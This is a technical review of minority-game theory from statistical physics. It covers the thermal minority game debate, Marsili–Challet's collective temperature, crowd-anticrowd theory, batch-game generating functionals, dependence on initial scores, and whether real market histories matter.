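In a magnet, temperature sets how strongly the spins fluctuate. The inverse temperature β in the replica calculation is only a mathematical device, but the agents can also behave randomly, because they need not always use their better-scoring strategy. In 1999, physicists at Oxford described this randomness with the formula for a temperature. Researchers then argued about whether it affects the volatility, and the outcome reversed the analogy, because the population as a whole behaves as if it were colder when each agent chooses more randomly.

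### The thermal minority game

Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues (1999), in *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market*, replaced the two actions with bids of any size. A strategy is a point on a sphere in D dimensions, the information is a random direction, and the bid is the projection of the strategy onto that direction. D replaces P, the number of information states, so D/N replaces α. In simulations with 100 agents, this game had the same volatility curve as the original.

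They also let agents make mistakes by using each strategy with probability proportional to exp(score/T). At T = 0 an agent always uses its higher-scoring strategy, and at infinite T it chooses at random. If one strategy is a point ahead of the other, the agent uses it 73% of the time at T = 1 and 52% of the time at T = 10. This is the rule with the learning rate Γ from earlier sections, except that scores change by −bid × A/N in each round instead of −a × A/P. A temperature T therefore corresponds to Γ = α/T.

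At α = 0.1, in the crowded phase, raising T brought the volatility below the coin-tossing level. It stayed there while T rose by a factor of more than 100, then climbed back. At α = 0.25, where the agents already did better than chance, some randomness lowered the volatility further. Above α_c it brought no improvement. Randomness helps in the crowded phase because it stops agents from all switching strategies together.

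### The dispute over T

Challet, Marsili and Zecchina (2000), in *Comment on: Thermal model for Adaptive Competition in a Market*, argued that T only sets the pace of learning. Agents need about D rounds to test a strategy in every direction, and averaging over that many rounds gave an equation in which 1/T multiplies the whole right-hand side. Doubling T therefore halves the speed of learning but leaves the final state unchanged. The ordinary minority game follows the same equation, so they concluded that the replica solution covers the thermal game too.

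They blamed the rise in volatility at high T on simulations that had stopped too early. To show that the game slows down in proportion to both D and T, they ran the game at α = 0.1 with D between 25 and 100, keeping D × T at 100,000. The volatility followed the same path over time in every case.

In their *Reply to Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"* (2000), Cavagna and colleagues objected to averaging over the agents' choices. An agent with two strategies uses one or the other, but the averaged equation has it play a blend of the two, which the rules don't allow. The averaging also loses the fluctuations that agents share. In their simulations at T = 0.32, the averaged equation gave the wrong volatility below α_c. They also rejected the claim to an exact solution, because the replica solution assumes that the agents' habits settle down, which they considered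 false in that phase.

Cavagna and colleagues accepted that the rise in volatility at high T was an artefact, because the game needs about N × T rounds to settle. For 100 agents at T = 100, that is 10,000 rounds, the length of the runs they had used when they introduced the game. Garrahan, Moro and Sherrington (2000) explained the delay in *Continuous time dynamics of the Thermal Minority Game*. At high T, agents choose almost at random until the gap between their strategies' scores has grown to about T, and the scores influence their choices only after that. If the runs are long enough, volatility in the crowded phase stays low for any T above about 1.

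The reply quotes Challet, Marsili and Zecchina as saying that the collective behaviour "should be independent of T", but their May 2000 revision of the comment limits this to the phase above α_c. Below α_c, the behaviour is independent of T only if T exceeds a threshold that depends on α.

### A collective temperature

Marsili and Challet settled most of the dispute in 2001 by keeping the noise that the averaged equation had dropped. Let y_i be Γ times half the difference between agent i's two scores, so that its soft spin at any moment is tanh(y_i). With time t measured in units of P/Γ rounds, the equation is

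dy_i/dt = −h_i − Σ J_ij tanh(y_j) + noise_i.

Without noise, the scores follow the slow descent on H described earlier. The noise comes from the random information and the agents' random choices, which make many small changes to each score. The size of these changes depends on the typical imbalance σ, and the changes to two agents' scores are correlated in proportion to their coupling J_ij.

The couplings appear in both the drift and the noise, which makes the equation solvable. Above α_c, the long-run probability of finding an unfrozen agent at y is proportional to

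exp(−β[ln cosh(y) − m y]), with β = 2αN/(Γσ²),

where m is the agent's average soft spin. This has the form exp(−E/T) of a magnet, with 1/β as the temperature. Since 1/β is proportional to Γ, fast learners make a hot population. In terms of the thermal game's own parameter, 1/β equals σ²/(2NT), so raising each agent's T lowers the temperature of the whole.

At α = 0.5, where σ²/N is about 0.17, β is about 5.9/Γ. If an agent uses its two strategies equally often in the long run, its probability of using the first typically varies between about 30% and 70% at Γ = 1, and between about 48% and 52% at Γ = 0.01.

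Heating a magnet changes both its average state and its fluctuations, because the same energy determines both. In the game, H determines the agents' average habits, while the expression in the exponent determines how far each agent deviates from them. Above α_c, a higher Γ increases these deviations without changing the averages. The deviations are also why H steadily decreases only as Γ goes to zero, because at any finite Γ the agents' habits keep moving around the minimum, at a distance of order √Γ.

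The exponential form depends on treating the noise as equally strong in all states and at all times. Coolen and Heimel, in *Dynamical Solution of the On-Line Minority Game*, point out that the game lacks detailed balance, the property of systems in equilibrium that every change is as frequent as its reverse, so strictly speaking it has no equilibrium and no temperature. They derived equations for large populations without approximating the noise, and found that both earlier versions were incomplete. Garrahan and colleagues had left out the noise from the random information, and Marsili and Challet had replaced a changing noise strength with its average. Neither simplification affects the frozen share or the critical point, which are the same even if one ignores the noise entirely.

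### Shared fluctuations below α_c

The third term that Marsili and Challet added to the formula for σ², to account for the fluctuations that agents share, is

Σ J_ij ⟨(tanh y_i − m_i)(tanh y_j − m_j)⟩,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different agents and the brackets denote a long-run average.

Above α_c, this term is zero because there are fewer unfrozen agents than information states, so their scores can fluctuate independently. Simulations confirmed that σ² does not depend on Γ there. Coolen and Heimel are more cautious because their exact expression for the volatility also contains short-lived correlations. Γ disappears only when they drop these correlations, a step they could not justify in general.

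Below α_c, the agents' score gaps cannot all move independently. In a game with 1,000 agents and 100 states, for example, whenever a state comes up, every agent's score gap changes by the same number multiplied by the agent's own ξ for that state. After any number of rounds, 100 running totals, one per state, therefore determine how far all 1,000 gaps have moved.

If J_ij is positive, the first strategies of agents i and j tend to prescribe the same action, and the same kicks push both agents towards or away from those strategies. If J_ij is negative, their first strategies tend to prescribe opposite actions, but the kicks also push the agents in opposite directions, so their actions still shift the same way. Both kinds of pair raise the volatility. Marsili and Challet estimated the sum over all pairs by assuming that the shared fluctuations are proportional to J_ij. The third term is then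 proportional to Σ J_ij², which is about N/(4α), so σ²/N grows as 1/α, as Savit and colleagues had found in simulations.

The volatility also feeds back on itself, because larger imbalances give larger kicks, which raise 1/β and with it the shared fluctuations. One therefore has to solve for σ² and β together. For slow learners with equal starting scores, Marsili and Challet found

σ²/N ≈ ½(1 − Q)[1 + Γ(1 − Q + α(1 − 3Q))/(4α)].

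At α = 0.1, this gives 0.44 in the limit of slow learning and 0.55 at Γ = 0.1. For faster learners, numerical solutions agreed with simulations of 160 to 640 agents, except for discrepancies at large Γ that shrank as the population grew.

Above α_c, T therefore affects only the speed of learning, as Challet and colleagues argued. Cavagna and colleagues were also right that shared fluctuations matter below α_c.

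### Errors that agents never outgrow

These results apply when the probability of a mistake depends on the size of the gap between an agent's scores. A frozen agent's gap keeps growing, so the agent eventually stops making mistakes at any finite T. Sherrington, Coolen and Heimel (2002), in *Stochastic decision-making in the minority game*, compared this kind of error with one whose rate depends only on which strategy is ahead. In a version of the second kind that Garrahan and colleagues simulated, an agent uses its worse strategy 12% of the time at T = 1, however far behind that strategy is.

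Persistent errors change the long-run state at every α. Above α_c, any amount of error raises the volatility, while below α_c the volatility is lowest at a certain level of error. The critical point moves from 0.3374 towards zero as T increases, but stays fixed under the rule based on the size of the gap. Two rules that make agents equally random at first can therefore have different long-run effects. This has no parallel in a magnet, where the temperature alone determines the probabilities.

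### When the crowd swings

The shared fluctuations of fast learners can turn into regular swings. Marsili and Challet, in *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets*, showed this with a game that has only one information state, in which every agent chooses freely between +1 and −1. If all agents start with equal scores, they all have the same y in every round. In a large population A is close to N tanh(y), so with scores that change by −a × A/N,

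y becomes y − Γ tanh(y).

When y is small, tanh(y) is almost equal to y, so each round multiplies y by about 1 − Γ. At Γ = 1.8, a small preference of 0.1 becomes −0.08, then 0.064, and keeps shrinking toward zero. At Γ = 2.5, it becomes −0.15, then 0.22, and grows until y alternates between +0.89 and −0.89. In a population of 1,000, about 855 then choose one side in one round and about 855 choose the other in the next.

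The swings begin at Γ = 2. The average of A remains zero, so an observer who looks only at averages finds nothing to predict, but σ² is about half of N². (The paper gives σ² as N²y², which for larger Γ would exceed the largest possible value, N². It should be N² tanh²(y).)

With many information states, each state has its own swing, from one occurrence of that state to the next. To find when the swings start, Marsili and Challet tested whether a small disturbance to the agents' habits grows by the time the same state returns. It grows if Γ exceeds

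Γ_c = 4/[(1 − Q)(1 + √α)²].

As α goes to zero, this approaches 4. That is twice the value for the simple game because, in a given state, about half the agents have two tables that agree and so cannot react. At α_c it is about 7.03. In the thermal game these values correspond to T = 0.25 and T = 0.14.

Dividing scores by P instead of N multiplies Γ_c by α, so at α = 0.1 it is about 0.26 instead of 2.6. Marsili and Challet's 2001 paper divides by P but prints the formula without this factor. Their simulations show a gradual change around the threshold instead of a sharp transition.

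The calculation ignores the noise, and by itself does not explain why the swings occur only below α_c. They occur there because many combinations of habits have H = 0 in that phase, so the population can jump back and forth between them while the average imbalance in each state stays at zero. Above α_c, only one combination minimises H.

### Crowds and anticrowds

In *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, Hart, Jefferies and colleagues explain the volatility without spins or an energy. They group strategies into pairs of exact opposites. Agents using a strategy act as a crowd, and those using its opposite act as an anticrowd that cancels part of the crowd's effect. The theory uses a reduced set of 2P strategies, in which strategies from different pairs agree in exactly half of the states. The pairs therefore contribute independently, and σ² is the sum of the squared differences in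 size between each crowd and its anticrowd.

With a memory of two rounds, the reduced set has eight strategies. Suppose 64 agents draw two each and always use the one with the better score. On average, 15 agents hold the top-scoring strategy and use it, while only one has drawn the worst strategy twice and has to use it. Opposite strategies have opposite scores, so the best strategy is paired with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on.

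| Ranks of the paired strategies | Crowd | Anticrowd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 and 7 | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 and 6 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The squared differences add up to 336, compared with 64 for coin tossing. In general, this calculation gives σ²/N ≈ 1/(3α) at small α. The result would be half as large if a strategy's popularity were unrelated to that of its opposite. Most simulated games fell between these two values.

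The table also shows why randomness helps. If every agent used its worse strategy a quarter of the time, some would move from each crowd to its anticrowd. The average differences would halve, and their contribution to σ² would fall from 336 to 84.

With 101 agents, as memory lengthens to about five rounds, the opposites of popular strategies become popular too, and the opposing crowds largely cancel out. At a memory of ten rounds, there are far more strategies than agents, so hardly any agents share one and the volatility approaches the coin-tossing level. For large α and two strategies per agent, the theory gives σ²/N ≈ 1 − 1/α, the same as the replica solution.

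Hart and colleagues' results closely matched simulations of 101 agents with two, three and four strategies each. However, they used the simulations to obtain the number of agents using each strategy, or the probability that a popular strategy's opposite is also popular. At intermediate memory lengths, the theory therefore explains the volatility from the agents' choices but does not predict those choices from the rules. It also gives no value for α_c. It does cover fast learners in the crowded phase, where the replica solution fails. Marsili and Challet acknowledged that an earlier version of the theory agreed well with simulations there, although it left out the swings over time.

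## Dependence on the starting point

Several results for the crowded phase depend on all agents starting with equal scores. Above α_c, this condition makes no difference. Below α_c, agents that start with a strong preference for one of their strategies can produce less than a tenth of the volatility that agents with equal starting scores do. The predictability H cannot explain this difference because it is zero in both cases. Determining which state a population reaches requires following the learning process, as Heimel and Coolen (2001) did in *Generating functional analysis of the dynamics of the batch minority game*.

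### Detailed balance

A system satisfies detailed balance if, in the long run, it moves from any state X to any state Y as often as from Y to X. A magnet in equilibrium does this. Suppose two arrangements of its spins differ by one flip and by 2 units of energy, at T = 1. The flip to the lower energy is 7.4 times as likely as the reverse flip, but the magnet is in the lower arrangement 7.4 times as often, so the two flows cancel. This is why exp(−E/T) gives the relative probabilities of the magnet's arrangements. A system that only ever moves from X to Y to Z and back to X spends equal time in each state but violates detailed balance. A viewer could tell if a film of this system was played backwards, but not if the film showed a magnet in equilibrium.

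Learning in the minority game cannot be reversed. Suppose the agents always use their higher-scoring strategy and their actions sum to +7 in some information state. Every agent whose strategies prescribe different actions in that state then adjusts its scores by an amount proportional to 7. Undoing this adjustment would require a total of exactly −7 the next time the state occurs. If no agent has switched strategies in the meantime, the total is +7 again, and the scores move further in the same direction.

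Coolen concludes in *Non-equilibrium statistical mechanics of Minority Games* that one has to solve the game's dynamics directly. He also notes that the game's rules themselves violate detailed balance, while the microscopic rules of a spin glass satisfy it and violations emerge only when the number of spins becomes infinite.

The replica calculation therefore needs a separate justification, which Marsili and Challet supplied by showing that the agents' long-run habits minimise H at any learning rate. But below α_c, H has many minima, and their argument does not determine which one the agents reach.

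### The batch game

Heimel and Coolen simplified the game by letting agents update their scores only after many rounds, during which each agent keeps to one strategy. Earlier simulations had shown that this hardly changes the volatility. Over so many rounds every information state comes up about equally often, so an average over all states can replace their random sequence. Physicists call this version the batch game, and the version with an update after every round the on-line game.

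Let d_i again be half the difference between the scores of agent i's two strategies, and let s_i be +1 or −1 according to the sign of d_i. In the batch game,

d_i(t+1) = d_i(t) − 2α[h_i + Σ J_ij s_j(t)],

where t counts updates, and the factor 2α comes from the unit in which Heimel and Coolen measure scores. Once the agents have their strategy tables and starting scores, nothing random remains.

### One agent in place of many

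Heimel and Coolen analysed the batch game with generating functionals, a method that Cirano De Dominicis developed in the 1970s and that physicists then used for spin glasses. The generating functional sums over every possible path of the scores d_i(t), weighting each path by its probability and by a factor exp(i Σ ψ_i(t) d_i(t)), where the ψ_i(t) are auxiliary numbers. Differentiating with respect to these numbers gives the average of any score at any time, or of products of scores at different times.

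If all the auxiliary numbers are zero, the sum equals 1 whatever the strategy tables are, because probabilities add up to 1. One can therefore average it over the tables directly. Unlike the replica method, this calculation doesn't involve the logarithm of Z, so it doesn't need copies of the game or a number n that shrinks to zero.

After the averaging, the agents affect one another only through two functions:

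- C(t, t′) is the average of s(t) × s(t′), which shows how far agents' choices at time t resemble their choices at time t′.
- G(t, t′) is the change in an agent's average choice at time t if something nudges its score gap at time t′.

As in the replica calculation, one set of values dominates when N is large. What remains is the equation of a single agent:

d(t+1) = d(t) − α Σ R(t, t′) s(t′) + √α noise(t),

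where the sum runs over all times t′ up to t, and R is the inverse of the matrix 1 + G. Written as a series, R = 1 − G + G² − …. The 1 stands for the agent's own effect on the total, which counts against the strategy it is using. The term −G is the response of the other agents to that effect, G² is their response to the response, and so on. Through these terms the agent's past choices keep influencing its scores, so the process has a memory even though the original game has none beyond the current scores.

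The noise represents everybody else. It follows a normal distribution, with

⟨noise(t) noise(t′)⟩ = Σ R(t, u)[1 + C(u, u′)]R(t′, u′),

summed over u and u′. Inside the bracket, the 1 comes from agents who have no choice in a given state, and C comes from the others. The volatility is half the variance of this noise: σ²/N = ½⟨noise(t)²⟩.

The equation is self-consistent because C and G determine the noise and the memory but are themselves averages over the agent's behaviour. Sherrington warns against confusing this agent with the representative agent of economics, who stands for everybody and behaves predictably. Solving the equation requires a collection of agents, each with its own draw of the noise, whose average behaviour must reproduce the C and G used in the equation.

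Each round depends only on earlier ones, so the dynamics can be calculated forward from the start. In the first round the noise has variance 2, so σ²/N = 1, the coin-tossing level. After that, σ²/N depends on the starting scores. At α = 0.1, Heimel and Coolen's formulas imply that if all scores start equal, 59% of the agents change strategy at the first update and σ²/N rises to 2.6. If every agent starts with a gap of 1 between its strategies' scores, only about 2% change strategy, and σ²/N falls to 0.6.

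Further steps quickly become too complicated to write out, but a computer can continue by simulating many copies of the single agent and measuring C and G as it goes. Sherrington's review shows these calculations alongside simulations of the full game for starting gaps of 0, 0.5 and 1, as evidence that the single-agent equation is exact for large populations.

### The solution above α_c

To find the long-run state, Heimel and Coolen assumed that C and G eventually depend only on the time between t and t′, and that the effect of a temporary nudge dies out. The sum of G over all later times, called the integrated response, is then finite, and it is the same quantity as the replica method's susceptibility χ.

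Averaging the single-agent equation over a long time gives

average drift of d = −αm/(1 + χ) + √α × (average noise),

where m is the agent's soft spin. If the average noise is small, the first term can cancel it, and the agent keeps switching with m = (1 + χ) × (average noise)/√α. If it is larger than √α/(1 + χ), even m = 1 or −1 is not enough to cancel it. The gap then grows without limit and the agent freezes. The average noise has variance (1 + Q)/(1 + χ)², and inserting this leads to exactly the equations for Q, χ and the frozen share that came from the replica method.

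The integrated response therefore becomes infinite at the same critical point, α_c ≈ 0.3374, although the dynamical calculation does not use an energy function. In simulations with 4,000 agents, Q and the share of frozen agents matched the theory closely above α_c but departed from it below.

The predictability H also has a dynamical meaning. Heimel and Coolen found that fluctuations of the total at two widely separated times still have a correlation of H/N.

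The volatility is harder to obtain, because it depends on how choices are correlated over short times, and the long-run equations do not determine this. Heimel and Coolen neglected the effect of past choices on agents who still switch, and obtained

σ²/N ≈ (1 + φ)/(2(1 + χ)²) + (1 − φ)/2,

where φ is the frozen share. This agreed well with their simulations. At α = 1.52 it gives 0.54, compared with 0.47 from the formula for the on-line game. Challet, De Martino and colleagues, in *Minority games with finite score memory*, explain that choices in batch games stay correlated for longer, so agents are not independent of one another as that formula assumes. The long-run quantities Q, χ and φ are the same in both games.

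In *Stationary states of a spherical Minority Game with ergodicity breaking* (2005), Galla and Sherrington changed the model to let agents play weighted combinations of their strategies, with a constraint only on the sum of the squared weights. This game still depends on the starting scores in one phase, but they could calculate its volatility exactly in the other. They said that the original game's non-ergodic phase was still not properly understood.

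### High and low volatility below α_c

Below α_c the single-agent equation remains valid, but the assumption of a finite integrated response fails. Heimel and Coolen therefore used their simulations to guide their analysis of the long-run state. In these simulations, when α is very small, nearly every agent either keeps the same strategy or changes it at every update. Assuming that all agents do one or the other, they found two kinds of solution.

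In one of the two states, σ²/N grows as 1/α as α falls. If all agents alternate between strategies, it is about 1/(πα), close to the 1/(3α) of the crowd-anticrowd theory. In the other state, nearly all agents keep to one strategy, and σ²/N shrinks in proportion to α.

The starting scores decide between them. An agent alternates only if the swing in its score gap is larger than its initial lead. The swing depends on the volatility, and the volatility depends on how many agents alternate. If every agent starts with the same lead d(0), the high-volatility solution requires a number y that satisfies

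2d(0)² = (y/π) exp(−y).

The right-hand side is largest at y = 1, so the equation has no solution if d(0) exceeds 1/√(2πe) ≈ 0.242. For comparison, when all agents alternate, a typical gap swings by about 0.3 to either side.

This threshold rests on an estimate of how the first few updates spread the agents' scores. Heimel and Coolen could not calculate the width of this spread, but the condition for the threshold does not depend on it. Simulations of 4,000 agents with α down to 0.0125 were compatible with a threshold near 0.242. The prediction is for α close to zero, but simulating smaller values would have taken too much computing time. The figure is for the batch game, which Coolen reports differs from the on-line game below α_c.

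Heimel and Coolen suggest that the starting scores may explain why earlier simulations disagreed about the volatility at small α. Many researchers had started all agents with equal scores, which leads to the high-volatility state.

Marsili and Challet extended the replica method to biased starts for slow learners in the on-line game. They changed the small term that selects one minimum of H so that it favours habits close to a chosen combination, instead of even use of both strategies. They used this to predict how Q is related to M, the extent to which agents still favour the strategies they preferred at the start. In simulations with 320 agents and 32 information states, the values of Q and M for populations with different starting leads fell on the predicted curve.

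As the starting lead increases, Q rises and the loss σ²/N = (1 − Q)/2 falls. In the limit of a very strong bias, Heimel and De Martino's equation for Q implies that σ²/N is about α/3. At α = 0.1 this is 0.03, compared with 0.44 for slow learners who start with equal scores. The total loss σ² in this limit is about P/3, regardless of the number of agents.

Nearly all agents in such a population use only one strategy, because that strategy starts with a score lead that later results never overturn. This is consistent with the earlier statement that no agent freezes below α_c, since these agents' score gaps do not grow, whereas those of frozen agents above α_c do.

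### Why the starting scores persist

The three-agent game from earlier shows why the lead survives. In state 1 only agents 1 and 2 have a choice, and their first strategies agree, so any result changes d₁ and d₂ by the same amount. In state 2 only agents 2 and 3 have a choice, and their first strategies disagree, so any result changes d₂ and d₃ by opposite amounts. The combination

d₁ − d₂ − d₃

therefore never changes, whatever sequence of states and totals occurs.

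If all scores start equal, this combination is zero. It is still zero at only one point on the line H = 0, m₁ = 0.36, m₂ = 0.64, m₃ = −0.36, which is where the agents ended up, with a loss of 1.46. If agent 1 instead starts by using its first strategy 88% of the time, and agents 2 and 3 start by using their second strategies 88% of the time, slow learning takes them to about m₁ = 0.91, m₂ = 0.09, m₃ = −0.91, where H is also zero but the loss is 1.16. Starting leads matter only through the conserved combination, so if agent 1's lead equalled the sum of the other two agents' leads, the population would finish at the same point as it does from equal scores.

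In Marsili and Challet's general argument, a round in state μ moves the score gaps along the vector of the agents' ξ_i^μ, so any component of the gaps perpendicular to all P such vectors keeps its initial value. The same is true with the original payoff of one point per correct prediction, which changes only the size of each step.

With more agents than information states, some independent combinations of score gaps always stay fixed, about 900 of them in the earlier example with 1,000 agents and 100 states. Between α_c and 1, the starting scores still make no difference, because the gaps of frozen agents grow without limit and a fixed initial amount no longer affects anyone's behaviour. The starting scores matter only when unfrozen agents outnumber the information states, which by Galla and De Martino's count happens only below α_c.

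The argument can be tested by letting agents gradually forget old scores. Each conserved combination should then fade, and the final state should no longer depend on the start. *Minority games with finite score memory* multiplies every score by 1 − λ/P in each round, so the combinations shrink to 37% of their initial values after P/λ rounds. In its simulations of biased starts, the fluctuations first fell to a very low level, stayed there for a time of order 1/λ, and then rose. The simulations in *Stylized facts in minority games with memory* confirm that, with forgetting, the volatility settles at a value independent of the initial scores.

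Marsili and Challet found that σ² is the same for all the starting leads they tried when the learning rate Γ is far above the critical value at which the crowd begins to swing. The conserved combinations still exist, but the leads are small compared with the fluctuations. A strong bias raises the critical learning rate, which at α = 0.1 is about 13 times higher for the strongest bias than for equal scores.

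### Comparison with a cooled spin glass

Sherrington compares the game's volatility with the susceptibility of a spin glass, with α in the role of temperature. Below the critical α, the volatility depends on the starting scores, just as the susceptibility below the critical temperature depends on whether the field was on during cooling.

Spin glasses and minority games depend on their starting points for different reasons. A spin glass stays in its energy valley because leaving would require a climb in energy. Thermal fluctuations occasionally supply enough energy for small climbs. A sample with a finite number of spins would eventually visit every valley, and its state would no longer depend on how it was cooled, although this could take an extremely long time.

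In the game, the possible final states form a single flat region with no barriers between them. The agents stay where they are because no result can push their scores in the direction needed to move. Running the game longer or making the sequence of information states more random does not change this. The memory of the starting point is exact for any number of agents, even three, whereas a spin glass becomes truly non-ergodic only in the limit of infinitely many spins.

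### Memory onset

The conserved combinations disappear if agents correct for their own effect on the total. The correction adds a term to each agent's score gap that is proportional to η and to that agent's own choices, and this term can point in any direction. Galla and De Martino note that the same happens in any version where agents respond to individual totals. The starting scores might therefore stop mattering.

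When η is negative, so that agents exaggerate the imbalance they cause, Heimel and De Martino's theory for a single long-run state agreed with simulations of the batch game at every α they tried.

If η is positive, dependence on the starting point returns in another form. The integrated response stays finite, so a nudge has a limited total effect, but part of the effect of an early nudge becomes permanent. Score gaps are small in the first updates, so a slight disturbance can decide whether an agent freezes. Once it has frozen, its gap is too large for later disturbances to matter. Heimel and De Martino call the point where this begins the "memory onset". It lies on the line, described earlier, where replica symmetry breaks and Q is about 0.77.

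One test used pairs of identical games of 450 agents that started from slightly different scores. When Q was well below 0.77, both games reached the same long-run state. As Q approached 0.77, they reached different states. If the scores were changed slightly after 500 updates instead of at the start, the two games still reached the same state.

At the transition of the standard game, the integrated response becomes infinite and H falls to zero, whereas at the memory onset H is still positive and the integrated response is finite (it equals 1 when η = 0.25, for example). According to Galla and De Martino, the memory onset still seems to come first when η varies between agents and a finite share of them have positive values. They compare the onset to the transitions in spin-glass models.

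However, the resemblance is incomplete. After a mean-field spin glass is cooled, its response keeps changing over time, a behaviour called ageing. Heimel and De Martino found no sign of ageing in the game and suggested that this may be because the game lacks detailed balance. Their simulations ran for at most about 1,000 updates and could have missed very slow changes.

Forgetting erases the influence of the starting scores in the standard game, but not always in games with market impact. Some populations of forgetful agents that Marsili, Mulet and colleagues studied stayed coordinated only if they began that way. These agents had long since lost their initial scores, so their current behaviour must have preserved the effect of the starting point.

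## Whether the agents' history matters

The replica, cavity and batch calculations replace the record of past winners with a random number that all agents see. This approximation works well for standard agents, although it changes the volatility by several per cent above α_c and also matters in large populations at small α. It fails completely for agents who take full account of their own market impact.

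### Random histories

In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna (1999) kept the original rules but replaced the real record of the last M winners with a newly invented one in every round. With 101 agents and 100 draws of the strategy tables, the volatility followed the same curve as with the real record, including the minimum.

The invented string has to be the same for everyone. When Cavagna gave each agent a different one, the agents did no better than by tossing coins, because separate strings weaken the couplings between agents. For P = 64, a typical coupling avg(ξ_i ξ_j) is about 0.06 in size when agents share a string. If two agents read independent rows, the average of the product becomes the product of the averages, avg(ξ_i) × avg(ξ_j), which is typically about 0.008 in size, so the agents have almost no systematic effect on one another.

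Random information also makes the game easier to study. P no longer has to be a power of 2, so 101 agents can play with P = 34, which puts α almost exactly at the critical point. More importantly, the next round depends only on the current scores and not on what happened M rounds ago. The random game stands in for a complicated deterministic one, and Cavagna compared this to how physicists often study ordinary glass, which contains no quenched disorder, through spin glasses, which do.

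The argument that the substitution is harmless has three premises:

1. The history only tells agents which row of their tables to read. Payoffs depend on the total A and not on the history itself.
2. Scores change slowly, over about P rounds, so the agents' long-run behaviour depends on how often each row comes up and not on the order.
3. The real record brings up every row about equally often, as random draws do.

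The rules of the game guarantee that the history acts only as a row number. The other two premises are approximations.

Equal frequencies are easiest to justify below α_c, where H is zero and both sides are equally likely to win after every history. Only two histories can follow any given one. After "+1, −1", for instance, the next two-round history is either "−1, +1" or "−1, −1". Since both outcomes are equally likely each round, all histories are equally likely M rounds later, whatever the starting point.

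Above α_c, some histories favour one side. Challet and colleagues argued that all histories still occur nearly equally often, because many agents keep switching strategies. This makes the total vary between occurrences of the same history by about √(N(1 − Q)), which is of the same order as the average bias, √H. Either side can therefore win after any history, so the record does not get stuck.

### Unequal frequencies above α_c

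This argument shows that every history keeps occurring, but not that they occur equally often. Suppose M = 1, and +1 wins 75% of the time after a win for +1 but only 50% of the time after a win for −1. Then +1 is the last winner in two thirds of rounds.

Biases of this size are typical. When α is large, the fixed biases and the agents' own choices contribute equally to the variance of A, and the likelier side wins 75% of the time on average. Challet and Marsili (2000), in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, calculated how often each history occurs when random biases of this kind influence the record of winning sides. The frequencies differ from 1/P by amounts of order 1/P, so the relative differences do not disappear in a large game.

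Marsili and colleagues had concluded the opposite from simulations. They divided the entropy of the frequencies by ln P, which gives 1 if all frequencies are equal, and found that above α_c this ratio approached 1 as P grew. But the ratio approaches 1 for any fixed relative spread in the frequencies, because ln P keeps growing while the spread's effect on the entropy does not. With the spread that Coolen later measured, the ratio is about 0.98 at P = 1,024.

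In Challet and Marsili's simulations with a memory of eight rounds, real and random histories gave the same results below α_c. Above it, real histories gave lower volatility, lower predictability and more frozen agents.

In *Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories*, Coolen (2005) measured the frequencies in a game with 8,193 agents at α = 2 and found that their standard deviation was about 62% of their mean. With this spread, the equations for real histories, which are the same in both papers, give the values below.

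| At α = 2 | Random histories | Real histories |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen agents | 24% | 27% |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| H/N | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| σ²/N | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Predictability is about 12% lower and volatility about 8% lower. These equations and Challet and Marsili's simulations conflict with Coolen's statement, in his introduction, that the unequal frequencies do not affect the volatility or the frozen share in the standard game.

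The pull on an agent towards one of its strategies is a sum over histories, each weighted by how often it occurs. When some histories occur more often than others, this sum varies more from agent to agent, while the effect of an agent's own action stays at about ½, so more agents freeze. The game behaves as if it had fewer histories, and therefore a smaller α.

The uneven frequencies of the histories probably also explain why the frozen share in Challet and Marsili's 1999 simulations, which used the real record, fell as exp(−0.37α) rather than the estimated exp(−α/2). In Coolen's theory, the mean square of these frequencies at large α is 1.37 times what it would be if they were all equal. This has the same effect on freezing as dividing α by 1.37, which changes the estimate to exp(−0.365α).

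Challet and Marsili point out that random histories would give the right results if they had the correct, unequal frequencies. Nobody knows these frequencies in advance because they depend on the biases that the agents' behaviour produces, so Challet and Marsili solved for the frequencies and the agents' habits together. They took the shape of the frequency distribution from simulations.

Coolen used the generating functional method to derive the distribution of history frequencies, and found that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. His theory needs an equation for the total A as well as one for a single agent. A depends directly only on earlier totals that followed the same history. If the record stops depending on its past in far fewer than N rounds, the unequal frequencies are the only feature of real histories that affects Q and the frozen share.

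The critical point does not move, because the biases vanish and the frequencies become equal as α falls towards 0.3374. *Generating functional analysis of minority games with inner product strategy definitions* (Coolen and Shayeghi, 2007) similarly finds that, with one exception, games in which agents multiply the entries of the history by fixed weights instead of looking up a row have the same phases as the standard game.

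Replacing the real history with a random one is less reliable in other variants of the game. Coolen cites simulations in which random histories changed the volatility when agents scored their strategies differently or remembered different numbers of rounds.

### The order of histories at small α

Below α_c, all histories occur equally often, but their order can still matter. Ho, Man and colleagues (2005), in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, simulated up to 3,232 agents who always used their better-scoring strategy. For α below about 0.2, real histories gave higher volatility than random ones.

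The gap widened as the population grew. With random histories, σ²/N depended only on α, but with real histories it also rose with N. Populations of different sizes therefore do not fall on the single curve that Savit and colleagues had found, at least in this region. Earlier comparisons had used only 101 agents, and Ho and colleagues think that variation between runs hid the difference.

They trace the effect to a cycle in the real record. With M = 2, for example, the winners might repeat the sequence +, +, +, −, +, −, −, −. Over these eight rounds, each two-round history occurs twice, followed once by + and once by −. If strategies gain or lose one point per round, every score returns to its starting value.

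The real history tends to repeat every 2^(M+1) rounds, and the strategies' scores tend to reset at the same interval. Random histories have no such cycle. One history may come up three times before another comes up at all, so the scores of an agent's two strategies drift further apart. The agent then changes strategy less often, which slightly reduces crowding.

This finding is compatible with Coolen's theory. Ho and colleagues criticised that theory in *Comment on 'Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories'* (2005), but retracted the comment within days, after Coolen explained that he had solved his equations only above α_c.

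### When the history locks into a cycle

Agents who fully account for their market impact (η = 1) each settle on one strategy, so their behaviour is no longer random. A given history then always produces the same total, and therefore the same winning side and next history, so once a history recurs, the sequence repeats forever.

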